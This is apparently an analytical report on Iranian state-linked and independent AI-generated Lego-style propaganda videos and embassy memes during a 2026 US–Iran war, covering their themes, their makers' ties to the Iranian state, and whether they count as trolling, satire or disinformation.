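### Trump's age and health

Trump was 79 when the war began and turned 80 in June. Republicans had spent years calling Joe Biden too old to be president, and Trump's opponents now said the same of Trump. Rumors about his health were common enough over the Easter weekend that PBS carried a fact-check of them.

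The content on this theme was mostly simple mockery. Iran's embassy in Thailand posted a clip of Trump appearing to fall asleep at his Oval Office desk. Word In Black (2026), a news site run by Black American publishers, mentions a Lego-style video about him nodding off at a press conference. Other memes used the bruise on his right hand. The bruise is real, and the White House physician attributed it in 2025 to frequent handshaking and aspirin. Critics doubted the explanation, but the memes contain no evidence of anything worse.

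The gravestone in Explosive Media's "L.O.S.E.R." video is nastier. It is carved with Trump's name and "1946–2026", according to New Lines. Read literally, the dates were a prediction that Trump would die in 2026. They could also be read as a threat, since the United States and Israel had just killed Iran's supreme leader, and in 2024 American prosecutors had charged a man they described as a Revolutionary Guards asset with plotting to kill Trump. Americans who enjoyed jokes about a sleepy president may not have liked the gravestone.

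### "America First" or Israel first

Trump had promised to keep the United States out of new wars and to put ordinary American workers first. When he attacked Iran together with Israel, some of his best-known supporters on the right objected. This division best fits the term "wedge issue" because it was among Trump's own voters.

Al Jazeera's *Vengeance for all* describes Lego-style videos that show Trump's supporters in brick-red MAGA hats, with a soundtrack that turns his promises against him. Hidabroot, an Israeli Jewish website, reproduced a post in which Iran's embassy in The Hague captioned its *Toy Story* clip "'America First'… but it looks more like Israel comes first". Tabriz reports that Press TV, Iran's English-language state channel, challenged American policy by quoting its critics on the right, including the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and Joe Kent, whom Trump had appointed to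 run the National Counterterrorism Center.

One scene in the Venom clip is aimed at people who follow these feuds closely. Trump lies in bed in his pajamas beside Melania Trump, looking at his phone, while the parasite tells him to "call Tucker low IQ", to say that Candace is unattractive and to call Alex Jones "a nutjob". Tucker Carlson, Candace Owens and Jones are right-wing broadcasters with large audiences who had long supported Trump. Because the insults that divide his movement come from the parasite controlling him, a Carlson fan can blame the parasite and still feel sorry for the old Trump.

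The Wall Street Journal concluded that many of the memes were designed to separate Trump from his base and the United States from Israel. Some would not have helped separate Trump from his base. Iran's embassy in Ghana posted the notes of an imaginary future archeologist who digs up millions of MAGA hats and concludes that no civilization had produced "more headwear per capita" or achieved less, a joke for people who despise Trump's voters. Either the embassies had no common plan for winning over the right, or they cared more about getting laughs than about winning it over.

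The theme also suited the left, where opposition to Israel had grown during the war in Gaza. According to Pursuit's *AI propaganda memes are the unexpected frontline of Trump's war with Iran*, Iran had been encouraging Western protesters since then in order to weaken Western ties to Israel.

Parts of the "Israel First" message are true. Trump did make the promises, and the war raised energy prices. Americans disagree about whether he put Israel's interests ahead of America's, which is a political judgment. The claim that Netanyahu commands him is separate, and their going to war together doesn't establish it.

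### Antisemitic imagery

In the videos, Netanyahu often commands Trump. He appears as a puppet master pulling America's strings, and in another Lego-style video he leads Trump on a leash like a dog. In the *Toy Story* clip Trump is his doll, and in the blackmail videos he has the tapes. The idea that Jews secretly control governments is a central theme of modern antisemitism, best known from *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery published in Russia in 1903.

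The Wall Street Journal called the memes "timely, striking, and, often, antisemitic". HonestReporting accused them of promoting "antisemitic tropes about Jewish control of American foreign policy", and noted that the BBC had also pointed out antisemitic content. The journalist David Patrikarakos, in a post that HonestReporting reproduced, listed antisemitic tropes among the elements of a Lego-style video in April. HonestReporting exists to defend Israel against hostile coverage, but others made the same charge. The analyst quoted by 404 Media saw "a cartoonish antisemitism" in how the videos attribute Trump and Netanyahu's ordinary hawkishness to a supernatural evil.

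Cartoonists have drawn many leaders as other leaders' puppets, and Netanyahu led a government fighting this war. An American can think he has too much influence in Washington without being hostile to Jews. If the puppet strings were the only such image, the charge of antisemitism would be open to argument.

In the first Lego-style film of the war, Netanyahu runs through a tunnel full of rats, and Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats. In the Venom clip, Epstein, who was Jewish, becomes a parasite that takes over the American president and promises Israel's prime minister "the wars, the money, all of it". Each image has an innocent explanation. The rats may simply be there because the scene is set underground, and the parasite comes from Marvel. The Venom clip also didn't originate in Iran. But a viewer who sees several of these videos sees the same few men, two of them Jewish, serving the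 devil and secretly running America.

Explosive Media does not appear to have answered the charge publicly. Its spokesman told Al Jazeera in an interview that green in the films stands for Husayn and justice and red for the oppressor, and he disputed YouTube's claim that the videos were violent. Iranian officials usually respond to accusations of antisemitism by saying they oppose Zionism, not Judaism. The films' wording follows that line, and the closing caption of the first one blames "Zionist and American terrorists" for the deaths in Minab. That distinction would cover a rap about American support for Israel, but it is a poor defense of the parasite.

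### Race and protest

On 29 March Explosive Media posted the video "One Vengeance for All". A Native American chief rides across a moonlit plain, followed by Black Americans in chains and prisoners from Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers tortured detainees. Iranian soldiers then fix banners to their missiles. One reads "For the stolen Blacks", and others name Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the victims of wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the "children of Epstein island". Another is for Rachel Corrie, an American activist whom an Israeli bulldozer killed in Gaza in 2003. The missiles fly, and giant statues of Trump and Netanyahu collapse.

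Most of the history is accurate. Another banner refers to Iran Air Flight 655, which the US Navy did shoot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. But the connection between this history and the missile strikes is false. Iran fired at Israel, American bases and Gulf states because it was at war with the United States and Israel. The descendants of enslaved Americans had not asked for vengeance, and some were serving on the bases under attack.

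According to We Got This Covered, messaging about decades of American wrongdoing was meant for left-leaning Americans. A later video made that audience explicit. Max Lesser of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favors a hard line on Iran, described it in an interview for RFE/RL's *Lego, Hip-Hop, And Deepfakes*. In the video, an Iranian man talks with an anti-Trump liberal in Portland, Oregon, and there are references to Black Lives Matter protests and demonstrations against Trump. Portland suited the message because protests over the police killing of George Floyd went on there for months in 2020, and Trump tried to send the National Guard to the city in 2025. Lesser said that sympathetic Americans also seemed to be telling the makers what to put in the next video, which would help explain details like the Portland setting.

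The rap soundtracks also drew on Black American culture, and Black scholars had mixed views of this borrowing. Simon Howard, a psychologist at the University of Miami, told Word In Black that hip-hop is a "global language of resistance and identity" and that it made sense for Iranians to vent their frustration with America through it. A.D. Carson, who teaches hip-hop at the University of Virginia, saw "something to admire" in how the videos cut through political noise, but urged viewers to stay vigilant even when propaganda is funny.

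Brittany Bell Surratt of the Hip Hop Caucus, which organizes communities of color around racial and economic justice, was more critical. When AI copies the sound of hip-hop without the experience behind it, she said, "it extracts from the culture". American companies and musicians have long faced the same complaint. It is especially relevant here because the videos are presented as solidarity with Black Americans, but their rap comes from software trained on other people's recordings.

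Some listeners enjoyed the songs but felt uneasy about doing so. One Threads user felt "conflicted" about a video that expressed their own feelings about the Trump administration, and added that "it shouldn't be this catchy".

### Jesus and the pope

In April Trump's quarrel with Pope Leo XIV gave Iran a religious division to work on. Leo, the first American pope, had criticized Trump's policies, and three American cardinals who agreed with Leo appeared on *60 Minutes* on 12 April. One of them, Robert McElroy, had told worshippers at a recent vigil, "We are in the midst of an immoral war." Trump responded that Leo was "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy". He then posted a picture of himself as a Christ-like figure in a robe, with light coming from his hands. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a former Republican congresswoman and once one of his most loyal allies, called it "more than blasphemy".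 After deleting the picture, Trump said he had thought it showed him as a doctor working with the Red Cross.

Iran's embassy in Tajikistan posted its ten-second reply on the afternoon of Tuesday 14 April. Jesus comes down from the sky behind him as a narrator says, "Your reckoning has come." Jesus shouts, "What is this?" and punches him. The video animates a complaint Americans had made about an American picture, and it makes no checkable factual claim.

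Other officials took the pope's side. Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, praised "Pope Leo's fearless stand" on X, and the embassy in Belarus shared an Al Jazeera headline saying the pope had shown the world how to stand up to Trump. When Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, called Trump's attacks on Leo "unacceptable" and Trump attacked her too, the embassy in Thailand said it loved Italian people, soccer and food. Leo had criticized the war, but the posts blurred the difference between opposing a war on Iran and supporting Iran's government.

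These posts were the most likely to interest religious conservatives, and more than half of Catholic voters had backed Trump in 2024. According to Eurovision News Spotlight, some of his Christian followers were torn. The praise for Leo may have appealed to them. The punch is less likely to have done so, because a Christian who thought Trump's picture blasphemous could easily object to a Jesus who beats people bloody. The pro-Iran videos also often presented Iran's own leaders as holy, bathing them in heavenly light.

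### What the content left out

Earlier in 2026, Iranians protested across the country over a currency devaluation and economic mismanagement, and government forces killed many of them. The United Nations estimates that thousands died, according to RTÉ, while Morrow puts the toll in the tens of thousands. Morrow adds that Iran's videos, which include a series about victims of state violence, mention neither the protests nor the killings. The series also leaves out most of Iran's military losses, including heavy damage to its navy and air force.

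The authorities restricted the internet as part of the crackdown and imposed a near-total blackout when the war began. Iranian diplomats were joking on X, in English, while most people in Iran couldn't open the site. Ordinary Iranians therefore had little chance to reply to posts made in their name, or to tell the Americans enjoying the videos what life under the government was like.

The treatment of gay people is the most blatant case. Lesser was surprised to see rainbow imagery among the symbols meant for progressive Americans, since Iran is, in his words, "an extremely anti-gay country". Iranian law allows the death penalty for sex between men. Most of the other cases are omissions, but the rainbow imagery suggests a sympathy that the Iranian state doesn't have.

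Some people who shared the videos were not fooled about Iran. Emma Briant of the University of Notre Dame told RTÉ that by starting the war, Trump had moved the world's attention away from "just how evil the Iranian regime is" and let Iran set the terms of the discussion. The Iranian journalist Mahsa Aminolahi put more of the responsibility on the audience. She told Eurovision News Spotlight that some Western opponents of American power have no way to understand human rights abuses in Iran, or don't want to. A video that confirms what they already think about America then feels true as a whole.

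Critics of the Iranian government have used the same toy figures to show some of what the propaganda leaves out. In one Lego-style video that Tabriz describes, Mojtaba Khamenei and Ghalibaf enter a tunnel of horrors, and the Iranian people drag them away.

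## Who made the content and how close they were to the Iranian state

A video's style and politics don't show who made it. Critics of the Iranian government also make Lego-style videos, and many people outside Iran opposed the war and disliked Trump. Judging how close a maker was to the Iranian state requires other evidence, such as who runs the account, who paid for the work and how the maker got online.

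The videos' makers can be connected to the Iranian state in different ways, and one maker can have several kinds of connection at once. Headlines tend to present the videos as either "regime propaganda" or the work of independent artists.

| Connection | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Officials or a state body produce the content | The Zimbabwe embassy's "We've lost the keys" |
| Ordered | The state commissions work before it exists | Some Explosive Media projects, by its representative's account |
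| Bought | State outlets pay for finished work | Explosive Media videos sold for broadcast |
| Permitted | The authorities let the maker work, for instance by granting internet access | Explosive Media's "journalist internet" |
| Promoted | State accounts share the work, with or without the maker's agreement | The German "Blockade" song |
| Unconnected | No evidence of any of the above | Nukta Media's Lego-style film in Pakistan |

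A state has less control over finished work it buys than over work it orders, because the maker of finished work has already chosen the subject. In practice the difference can be small, since a studio that wants to sell to state television soon learns what it likes. State promotion of a video is the weakest evidence of the maker's ties to the state, because an embassy can share a video without the maker's knowledge.

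### Official accounts

The jokes posted by Iranian embassies are the easiest content to link to the Iranian state. X sells its blue badge to anyone, and many of the embassy accounts don't have one, so Eurovision News Spotlight checked the accounts it analysed against a list on the Iranian foreign ministry's website. Every account was on the list.

The Iranian state is responsible for what its embassies post. Trump had threatened to send Iran back to the "Stone Ages", and after he swore at Iran online, the embassy in Thailand wrote that he "swears like a teenager" and that the United States seemed to have reached the Stone Age first. *With Legos, trolling and Twain, Iran pushes war narrative on social media* (Williams, 2026), an AFP report from 7 April, also describes posts from Ali Khamenei's accounts, which someone on the state's side was obviously still running after his death. One of them,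 an Easter message about following Jesus, reused remarks he had made in 1995.

An official account shows who is responsible for a post, but not who wrote it or whether anyone in Tehran approved it. Many embassies started joking at about the same time, which suggests they had at least general permission. The flowerpot exchange could have happened without a central office writing the jokes.

### What Explosive Media says about itself

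Explosive Media changed its account of its relationship with the government within about a week in April. In McNeil's report of 9 April, the group said it had no connection to the government. "We don't even receive any funding," it wrote, describing friends who volunteered, used their own laptops and paid for their own internet.

Days later, the BBC released its interview with Mr Explosive. According to The Jerusalem Post, he first denied working for the government, as he had in earlier interviews, then admitted under questioning that it was a "customer". Eurovision News Spotlight, summarizing the interview, reported that the government had commissioned several projects from the team.

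In a milder version that Al Jazeera published on 17 April, a spokesman for the group said that local media, "including some state-affiliated ones", sometimes bought its work for broadcast. "In practice, we create the content first," he said, adding that this preserved the group's independence.

The claim of "no funding" is hard to reconcile with having state customers, unless the group meant only that it received no subsidies. The other two statements conflict less. Commissions mean that the state ordered some of the work, while according to the version in Al Jazeera, state outlets chose from finished videos. A small studio could easily do both. But nobody has said publicly which projects the government ordered, what it paid or whether they included any of the Lego-style films. The government's orders could have been for Persian videos aimed at an audience in Iran.

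The admission deserves more weight than the denials because it undermined a claim the group had made repeatedly in interviews. The Wall Street Journal report that To Vima republished also concluded that the group appeared to have the rulers' approval and "a degree of financial help from the government". The report didn't give amounts or explain the basis for the funding claim.

The group says it has other sources of income, and it asks for donations in cryptocurrency. According to Gooya News, Mr Explosive said in the November interview with CGTN that a member of the US military was giving the group part of a monthly salary. There is no public evidence for this claim, which would be useful propaganda, and such payments would probably break American sanctions on Iran. Mr Explosive also repeated that the group was independent and not run by the government, which can be true of a company that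 has the government as a customer.

Other parts of the interviews show the group's sympathy for the Iranian state. Mr Explosive told the BBC it was "honorable to work for the homeland" and called the protests of the previous winter a "Trump-funded coup". He also rejected the charge of antisemitism, saying the videos were "anti-Zionist", a distinction Iranian officials also make. He defended an image of Netanyahu drinking blood as a reference to Netanyahu's "atrocities", but the accusation that Jews drink blood is one of the oldest antisemitic libels, so the distinction does little to answer the charge in that case.

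*Iran's Lego team* (Thoma, 2026), a short interview from July, is friendlier. It presents answers that a Greek activist obtained from the group and introduces them with praise for the group's integrity and humor. Asked why the videos went viral, the group credited God's grace and then "the power and legacy of our martyred leader", meaning Khamenei. Asked what it disliked about the current government, it replied, "We don't discuss our country's internal criticisms with foreign audiences." That answer is hard to interpret because loyalists would give it, but so would people who had private complaints and had just watched the government kill protesters.

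The group also tells some of the same stories as state media. In early April Iran shot down an American warplane, and American special forces rescued its two crew members. Tasnim, a news agency affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, called the rescue "Tabas II", after the desert site where an American attempt to free hostages ended in disaster in 1980. Explosive Media's film about the rescue shows American rescue aircraft going down, which Washington says did not happen. Mr Explosive told the BBC that there was possibly no lost pilot and that the Americans had come to steal uranium. The overlap could come from coordination, but the group could also have taken the story from Tasnim's published reports.

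### The argument from internet access

Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS, whom McNeil interviewed, argues that anyone in wartime Iran with the bandwidth to generate and upload these videos is "officially or unofficially cooperating with the regime".

Her argument starts from the wartime blackout, which had lasted 39 days by 7 April, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks. Iranians had long used VPNs to reach blocked sites such as X, but the blackout left most of them with only domestic services such as banking and ride-hailing apps. The government kept a "whitelist" of officials and influencers who could still get online. Explosive Media posted from Tehran throughout the blackout, and it probably also needed a good connection to make its films, because most commercial video generators run on their owners' servers. So the group was either on the whitelist or had found a way around the blackout.

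Some Iranians get around it with smuggled satellite terminals, and a studio could send its files to a friend abroad. Alimardani's inference is therefore strong for a team that posts constantly from Tehran, but not conclusive on its own. Mr Explosive's remark about "journalist internet" confirmed it for Explosive Media. The group may still have paid for its own internet, as it said earlier, since it could pay for a line that the government allowed.

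RTÉ calls the group's links to the government unclear but says the authorities would have shut it down by now if it lacked their support. But they might simply have tolerated it, at least at first, when its audience was small. The group's internet access does prove that it had permission, which matters more in Iran than it would in a country with an open internet, because the government could cut the group off at any time. If the group had made a film about the protesters killed that winter, the government would presumably have shut it down, so the authorities could rely on it to avoid such subjects without sending instructions.

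Al Jazeera reports that PersiaBoi and Southern Punk, two other creators of Lego-style videos, are in Iran. If they upload from inside the country, they too need permission or a workaround. Almost nothing else about them is public.

### The Canadian finding

The most detailed evidence about the people involved comes from RRM Canada, part of Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada. It concluded that Explosive Media is "likely linked" to Saeed Jalili, a former nuclear negotiator who represents the supreme leader on Iran's Supreme National Security Council. That finding is more cautious than the opening of the report, where RRM Canada says it has "directly linked" the videos to the Iranian state.

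The case depends on one presenter, who appears in more than twenty Persian-language videos on Explosive Media's Telegram channel, beginning with its earliest posts in June 2025. RRM Canada infers that he is probably involved in producing the content. That is plausible in a team of about ten, though a presenter may only read what someone else has written.

RRM Canada used Instagram to try to identify the presenter. On 17 March 2026, Explosive Media posted a Lego-style video there for Iran's end-of-year celebrations. The post tagged as a collaborator a man who "strongly resembles" the presenter. Meta requires people to approve such tags, so he must have agreed to it if the account was really his.

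According to RRM Canada, the man was on the social media team for Jalili's unsuccessful presidential campaign in June 2024 and continued to appear often on Jalili's Telegram and Instagram accounts. In a post that RRM Canada dates to June 2025, on one of Jalili's Telegram accounts, the man tells people to follow him at Explosive Media. RRM Canada thinks Jalili or his associates probably consented to this use of the account.

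The identification is based on the resemblance between a man in a video and a man in a profile picture, which can mislead. RRM Canada doesn't mention facial recognition or any other method. Part of the case would hold even if the presenter were someone else, because a former member of Jalili's campaign team would still have put his name to one of Explosive Media's Lego-style videos.

The tag may mean that the man helped make the video, or only that he helped spread it. Instagram lets several accounts publish one post together, and people often use this feature just to reach each other's followers. RRM Canada's screenshot shows three accounts on the post. The endnote lists the post under the third account, which belongs to neither the man nor Explosive Media and which the report never discusses.

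A bigger problem is that the dates conflict for the promotional post, the only direct link between Jalili's accounts and Explosive Media. The text dates the post to June 2025, but the endnote cites an Instagram post from 22 December 2024 and a Telegram post from 15 January 2025. RRM Canada dates Explosive Media's launch on both platforms to 25 June 2025, so the cited posts could hardly have sent anyone there unless the outlet was active earlier and RRM Canada missed it.

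A clerical error seems the most likely explanation. The two winter posts would fit the previous sentence, which says the man kept appearing on Jalili's accounts after the campaign. If the endnote was placed one sentence too late, the June 2025 post may well exist, but the report gives no reference that would let a reader check it. The report also spells the man's surname one way in the text and another in a screenshot, and it spells the Telegram account's name two ways. These errors are a reason to keep RRM Canada's word "likely" when repeating the finding, though they don't make it wrong.

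Even if every step is correct, the finding shows only a link to Jalili's circle through personnel and promotion. It contains no evidence that Jalili paid for the videos or directed their content. Jalili holds a state office, so a link to him is a link to the state. But he also has his own political following, and he lost the 2024 election to Masoud Pezeshkian, whose government ran the ministries during the war. In many countries, former campaign workers start media projects without taking orders from the candidate they worked for.

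The group also had support outside Jalili's side. Embassies and other state bodies shared its films. When YouTube closed its channel, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, complained on X that the platform had shut down an "independent" channel. The state broadcaster was still covering the group favorably on 2 December, in Press TV's *Iranian animation studio explosive media featured in World's 500 Most Influential Muslims* (2026).

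RRM Canada's evidence about people and Mr Explosive's admission about money are independent of each other. Together with the internet access and the promotion, they make "state-linked" a safe description of Explosive Media. Calling it "state-run" would require evidence that the state regularly gave it orders, and nobody has produced any.

### Who made "Narrative of Victory"?

AFP credited the Revayat-e Fath institute with the wordless film from early March and kept that attribution when it issued a corrected version of its report. Adnkronos' *Iran, Tehran's 'Lego' propaganda, video shows Trump and Netanyahu with the devil* (2026) stated the same day that the institute had "produced" the film. bne IntelliNews still credited the institute on 30 March.

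These reports may all come from one original claim. bne IntelliNews's account closely follows AFP's, including the phrase "tens of thousands of likes and shares", and the Italian news agency Adnkronos may also have used AFP's report. AFP wrote that the institute "released its video on state television" but did not say how it knew.

The name in the apparent watermark is weak evidence of who made the film, because it is also the film's title. *Revayat-e Fath* was the title of Morteza Avini's well-known television documentaries about Iran's war with Iraq in the 1980s, and the institute is named after them. Any Iranian studio might have borrowed a title that its viewers would associate with that war.

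The main evidence that Explosive Media made "Narrative of Victory" is that the plot matches Tabriz's account of the group's first film. A screenshot in RRM Canada's report is another hint. It shows the British channel GB News sharing a clip on TikTok with the words "Iran state TV releases Lego animated propaganda video", and RRM Canada's caption calls the clip an Explosive Media video. State television had shown "Narrative of Victory", so this is probably the same film. RRM Canada doesn't give its reasons for the attribution. It may have assumed that the film was Explosive Media's because the group was by far the most famous maker of such films by the time RRM Canada wrote the report.

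Both attributions could be right. Explosive Media says it makes videos first and then sells some of them to state-affiliated outlets for broadcast, so the institute could have bought and released a film that Explosive Media made. That would also explain why the film appeared online before it aired on state television. But this is a guess, and the film's maker remains uncertain without an original upload or a statement from the institute.

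Iranian state television used the Lego-style format before Explosive Media did. The Jewish Press reported that Iran's Channel 3 showed a Lego-style film about the twelve-day war on 24 June 2025, the day before Explosive Media opened its first accounts. The Jewish Press does not name the film's maker. Explosive Media may have taken the idea from state television, or some of the same people may have worked on both the film and the group's videos.

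### Makers outside Iran

The "Blockade" song shows why a video's maker and distributor should be identified separately. Iran's embassy in South Africa posted the AI video, in which Trump sings a parody of "Voyage Voyage", a 1980s hit by the French singer Desireless. The German comedian Snicklink made the parody. He replied with a new AI skit in which Trump protests, "You people are not supposed to publish my video."

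Snicklink made the complaint as a joke in Trump's voice, so it's hard to tell whether he really minded. Eurovision News Spotlight treats him as having no link to the Iranian government. The embassy shared his song but didn't make it, so counting everything the embassies shared as Iranian production would mean classifying him as an Iranian propagandist.

The same goes for the makers of the two blackmail videos, though their work is closer to Iran's message. TheForbiddenClothes, the merchandise seller behind the Venom clip, has also posted that the moon landing was fake, so it could have made the clip for money and out of a taste for conspiracy theories, without any help from Tehran. Mujtaba Arts made the video in which Netanyahu makes Trump dance, along with several like it. Iran's embassy in Bulgaria shared the dancing video, which shows that it liked the video.

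Imitators who never appeared on an embassy account were even further from the Iranian state. Nukta Media had its own reason to cover the peace talks, since Pakistan was hosting them. A group in Greece used the format in its campaign to close the American military base at Souda Bay in Crete. When the Greek activist asked Explosive Media about imitators like these, it replied, "We love all of them very much." Iranian films inspired both, but nobody has reported that either received Iranian money or instructions.

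The nurse in Milwaukee caused the most confusion, after the New York Post reported on his videos in July. NEWSru.co.il reported that he had 180,000 followers, mainly on Instagram and TikTok. Mako (2026), an Israeli news site, promised in its Hebrew headline to reveal who was behind "the Iranian Lego propaganda videos", as if they all came from a single source. His only reported contact with a state broadcaster was the April interview with RT, which is Russian. In it he called the United States a terrorist state and said that cheap online campaigns like this forced it to spend billions on counter-propaganda.

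Two of his videos concern the death of Senator Lindsey Graham, a supporter of the war, and an imagined attempt on the life of Laura Loomer, a far-right commentator. That same month, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran regime-backed Lego propaganda threatens Laura Loomer* attributed videos on these subjects to Explosive Media, which it described as linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Two makers could have picked the same subjects, but it seems more likely that the newspaper confused his work with Explosive Media's. The claimed link to the Guards also goes beyond the public evidence. A news site affiliated with the Guards has promoted Explosive Media's work, but the personal connection that RRM Canada found is to Jalili.

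This kind of mix-up matters more for someone living in the United States than for a studio in Tehran. American law protects much offensive political speech, but it requires people who do political publicity for a foreign government to register as its agents. Nobody has reported that Iran ordered or paid for the nurse's videos, or that he had any contact with Iranian officials.

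## Whether the content was trolling, satire or disinformation

Knowing who made a video doesn't settle whether it is trolling, satire or disinformation, because a state-linked studio can make a harmless joke and an unpaid sympathizer can spread a lie. Trolling is open ridicule meant to provoke a reaction and be shared. Satire criticizes real people through exaggeration, irony or parody, and works only if the audience notices the exaggeration. Disinformation is false content spread to deceive. Researchers usually call it misinformation when people pass on a falsehood they believe.

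A cartoon can be trolling, satire and disinformation at once if it ridicules Trump to get shares, exaggerates a real failing of his and includes a claim its maker knows is false. The label still matters in practice because governments and platforms have far more rules against deception than against rudeness.

### Brandt's argument

Jessica Brandt made the best-known case for calling the content trolling in her New York Times guest essay, which DT Next reprinted. Her reasoning has four steps:

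1. The Lego-style videos and similar satirical content don't pretend to be authentic.
2. Nobody, therefore, is deceived.
3. The content is therefore trolling, and neither disinformation nor traditional war propaganda.
4. Exposure and sanctions work against hidden campaigns, and watermarks and labels work against realistic fakes. Neither kind of tool applies to open, openly artificial ridicule.

Brandt concludes that Washington needs a different strategy. She calls deepfakes an urgent threat and acknowledges that deceptive material was also spreading, including AI videos of ruined buildings that nobody had attacked.

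The first step is well supported. For a working paper also titled *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. The fact-checkers, journalists and officials among them had expected people to misuse AI mostly for deceptive deepfakes of candidates and events, but such fakes were fairly rare. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to protect themselves from lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Some added labels, but more often a cartoonish or exaggerated look was enough. The researchers sort AI portrayals by whether the use of AI is obvious or hidden and whether they are flattering or derogatory. Most Lego-style videos of Trump would count as obvious and derogatory.

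The second step is weaker. "No one is being deceived because deception isn't the point," Brandt writes, but a maker's intent doesn't determine what a viewer believes. The first step also concerns only the pictures, and a viewer who knows they are artificial can still be wrong about who is behind them or whether their claims are true.

| Content | Could viewers take it for real footage? | Does it hide who is behind it? | Are its claims true? |
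|---|---|---|---|
| The Zimbabwe embassy's "We've lost the keys" | There is no footage | No | It makes no serious claim |
| Explosive Media's Lego-style videos | No | Partly, since the group denied its state ties | Some are |
| A picture of a bloodied school backpack from Iran's embassy in Austria | Yes | No | The strike was real, but AI made the picture |
| Invented women in Texas and Scotland who post for Iran | Occasionally | Yes | Some are, and much of the content is opinion |

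Brandt's argument fits the embassy joke well. It also applies to the images in a Lego-style video, since hardly anyone would mistake plastic figures for a recording of the war. Even a realistic video doesn't have to deceive. Myers and colleagues describe an AI video from the Iranian state network SSN TV that is plainly a joke, in which realistic imitations of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un laugh at Trump while listening to a rap song.

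### A studio that denied its state ties

The BBC noted that Explosive Media had called itself "totally independent" before its representative admitted that the Iranian government was a customer. If the government was already a customer when the group told the Associated Press that it had no connection to the government, the denial was knowingly false and fits the definition of disinformation more closely than most of the films' content does.

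Explosive Media misled people about how close it was to the state, but it never hid that it was in Tehran or that it wanted Iran to win. Most viewers probably never read the denial, because they came across the videos as reposts. It still matters for those who did, because they might trust a group of students with laptops more than a supplier praising the government it works for.

YouTube apparently closed the group's channel under a rule about deception. Earlier reports gave violent content as the reason, but the company told The National (2026) that the channel had broken its "spam, deceptive practices and scams policies". This counts against Brandt's claim that tools built against deception don't apply. However, the policy covers several kinds of abuse, and the statement doesn't specify which one YouTube found, so the company may not have considered the films themselves deceptive.

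### An accusation told as a joke

The plot of the Venom clip takes for granted that Netanyahu has compromising tapes of Trump, so a viewer could easily conclude that the tapes exist, even though no viewer will conclude that Epstein was an alien parasite. The joke in the *Toy Story* clip similarly only makes sense if Netanyahu controls Trump, though nobody believes that Trump is a doll. 404 Media describes a Lego-style film that depicts Trump as a pedophile. The film accuses a real person of a serious crime, and its toy animation is not evidence for the accusation.

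In a later article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt wrote that "you can't fact-check a joke". That is true of the parasite, but Eurovision News Spotlight did check the blackmail claim and found nothing to support it. People may still find the clip funny after reading a fact-check, but they can learn which part of the joke has no basis.

Whether the blackmail clips are disinformation depends on what the people spreading them believed, which outsiders don't know. The merchandise seller behind the Venom clip also denies the moon landing and may sincerely believe the tapes exist. The embassy that shared the clip may not have cared whether they do. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called talk that is indifferent to the truth "bullshit", which may describe the embassy's conduct better than "lying" does. The evidence supports only the conclusion that Iranian diplomats spread an unproven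 accusation in the form of satire.

### A real school bombing shown with toys

The first Lego-style film of the war invents a motive for the real strike on Minab by having a toy Trump fire on the classroom in a rage. Nobody would mistake the scene for real footage, but a viewer could still conclude from it that Trump killed the children on purpose.

By contrast, Iran's embassy in Austria responded to the same event by posting a realistic AI-generated picture of a child's bloodied backpack on 28 February and linking it to the school, Tuquero (2026) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. According to Tuquero, an official account commits disinformation when it posts an AI image to make people think the image shows a real incident. The embassy's post fits this definition if its staff knew AI had generated the picture, but they might have found it online and believed it was real.

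The fake picture also weakened the case it was meant to support. Mahsa Alimardani of WITNESS told Tuquero that exposing such fakes "provides ammunition for people denying the actual bombing occurred". Some people dismissed a real photograph of the children's burial site as fabricated. The toy film also shows a backpack in the rubble, but exposing it as artificial would prove nothing, because viewers already know that it is.

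### The threats of July 2026

Senator Lindsey Graham died on 12 July. According to The Jerusalem Post, Explosive Media then published a Lego-style video in which a cloaked figure frightens Graham at home and he has a fatal heart attack. A medic crosses "Lindsey" off a list, and the next name is "Laura". The caption on Telegram ended with a smiley and the words "Who's next?"

The far-right activist Laura Loomer took this as a death threat against her and said that a second video, "Bullseye Loomer", reinforced it. The channel also made figures of the commentators Mark Levin and Ben Shapiro, the Republican donor Miriam Adelson and the congressman Randy Fine, which the newspaper described as further threats. When X removed the Graham video and locked the account, the channel replied on Telegram that the video already had 1.9 million views and that removing it would not "bring Lindsey back to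 life".

The newspaper may have credited the videos to the wrong maker, since the Milwaukee nurse made videos on the same subjects, and who made them affects how frightening they are. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council told Tuquero that the apparatus behind Iran's social media campaigns also threatens and watches Iranian Americans. The nurse has no known connection to that apparatus.

The video falsely implies that Iran killed Graham, but the apparent threat is a bigger problem than the deception. A threat does harm when its target takes it seriously, even if its source and meaning are clear. The toys and the smiley allow the maker to call it a joke afterward, but American law doesn't always accept that excuse. A speaker can be guilty of making a threat without intending to carry it out, if the speaker knowingly ignored a substantial risk that others would take it as a threat of violence.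 A court would have to decide whether these videos meet that standard. "Trolling" may accurately describe their tone, but it doesn't cover Loomer's complaint.

### What can be said for Brandt

Brandt's position is stronger in the version she gave the Council on Foreign Relations. There she calls Iran's campaign "not fundamentally deceptive", which allows for some deception, and she mentions that Explosive Media changed its story. She also says that exposure and sanctions remain the right tools against covert networks.

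On this reading, her point is mainly about remedies. Viewers learn nothing new from an "AI-generated" label on a Lego-style video, and they don't need an investigation to know that an embassy speaks for its government. Even successfully correcting the blackmail claim would not weaken the joke about Trump backing down, because the truce it mocks was real. Much of the content's appeal comes from facts and opinions like these.

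A broad definition of disinformation would also cover much ordinary political humor. American cartoonists and comedians often attribute invented motives to presidents. If a cartoon that shows Trump starting a war to distract from the Epstein files is disinformation when an Iranian posts it, it is hard to explain why the same cartoon by an American isn't, unless the definition depends on nationality.

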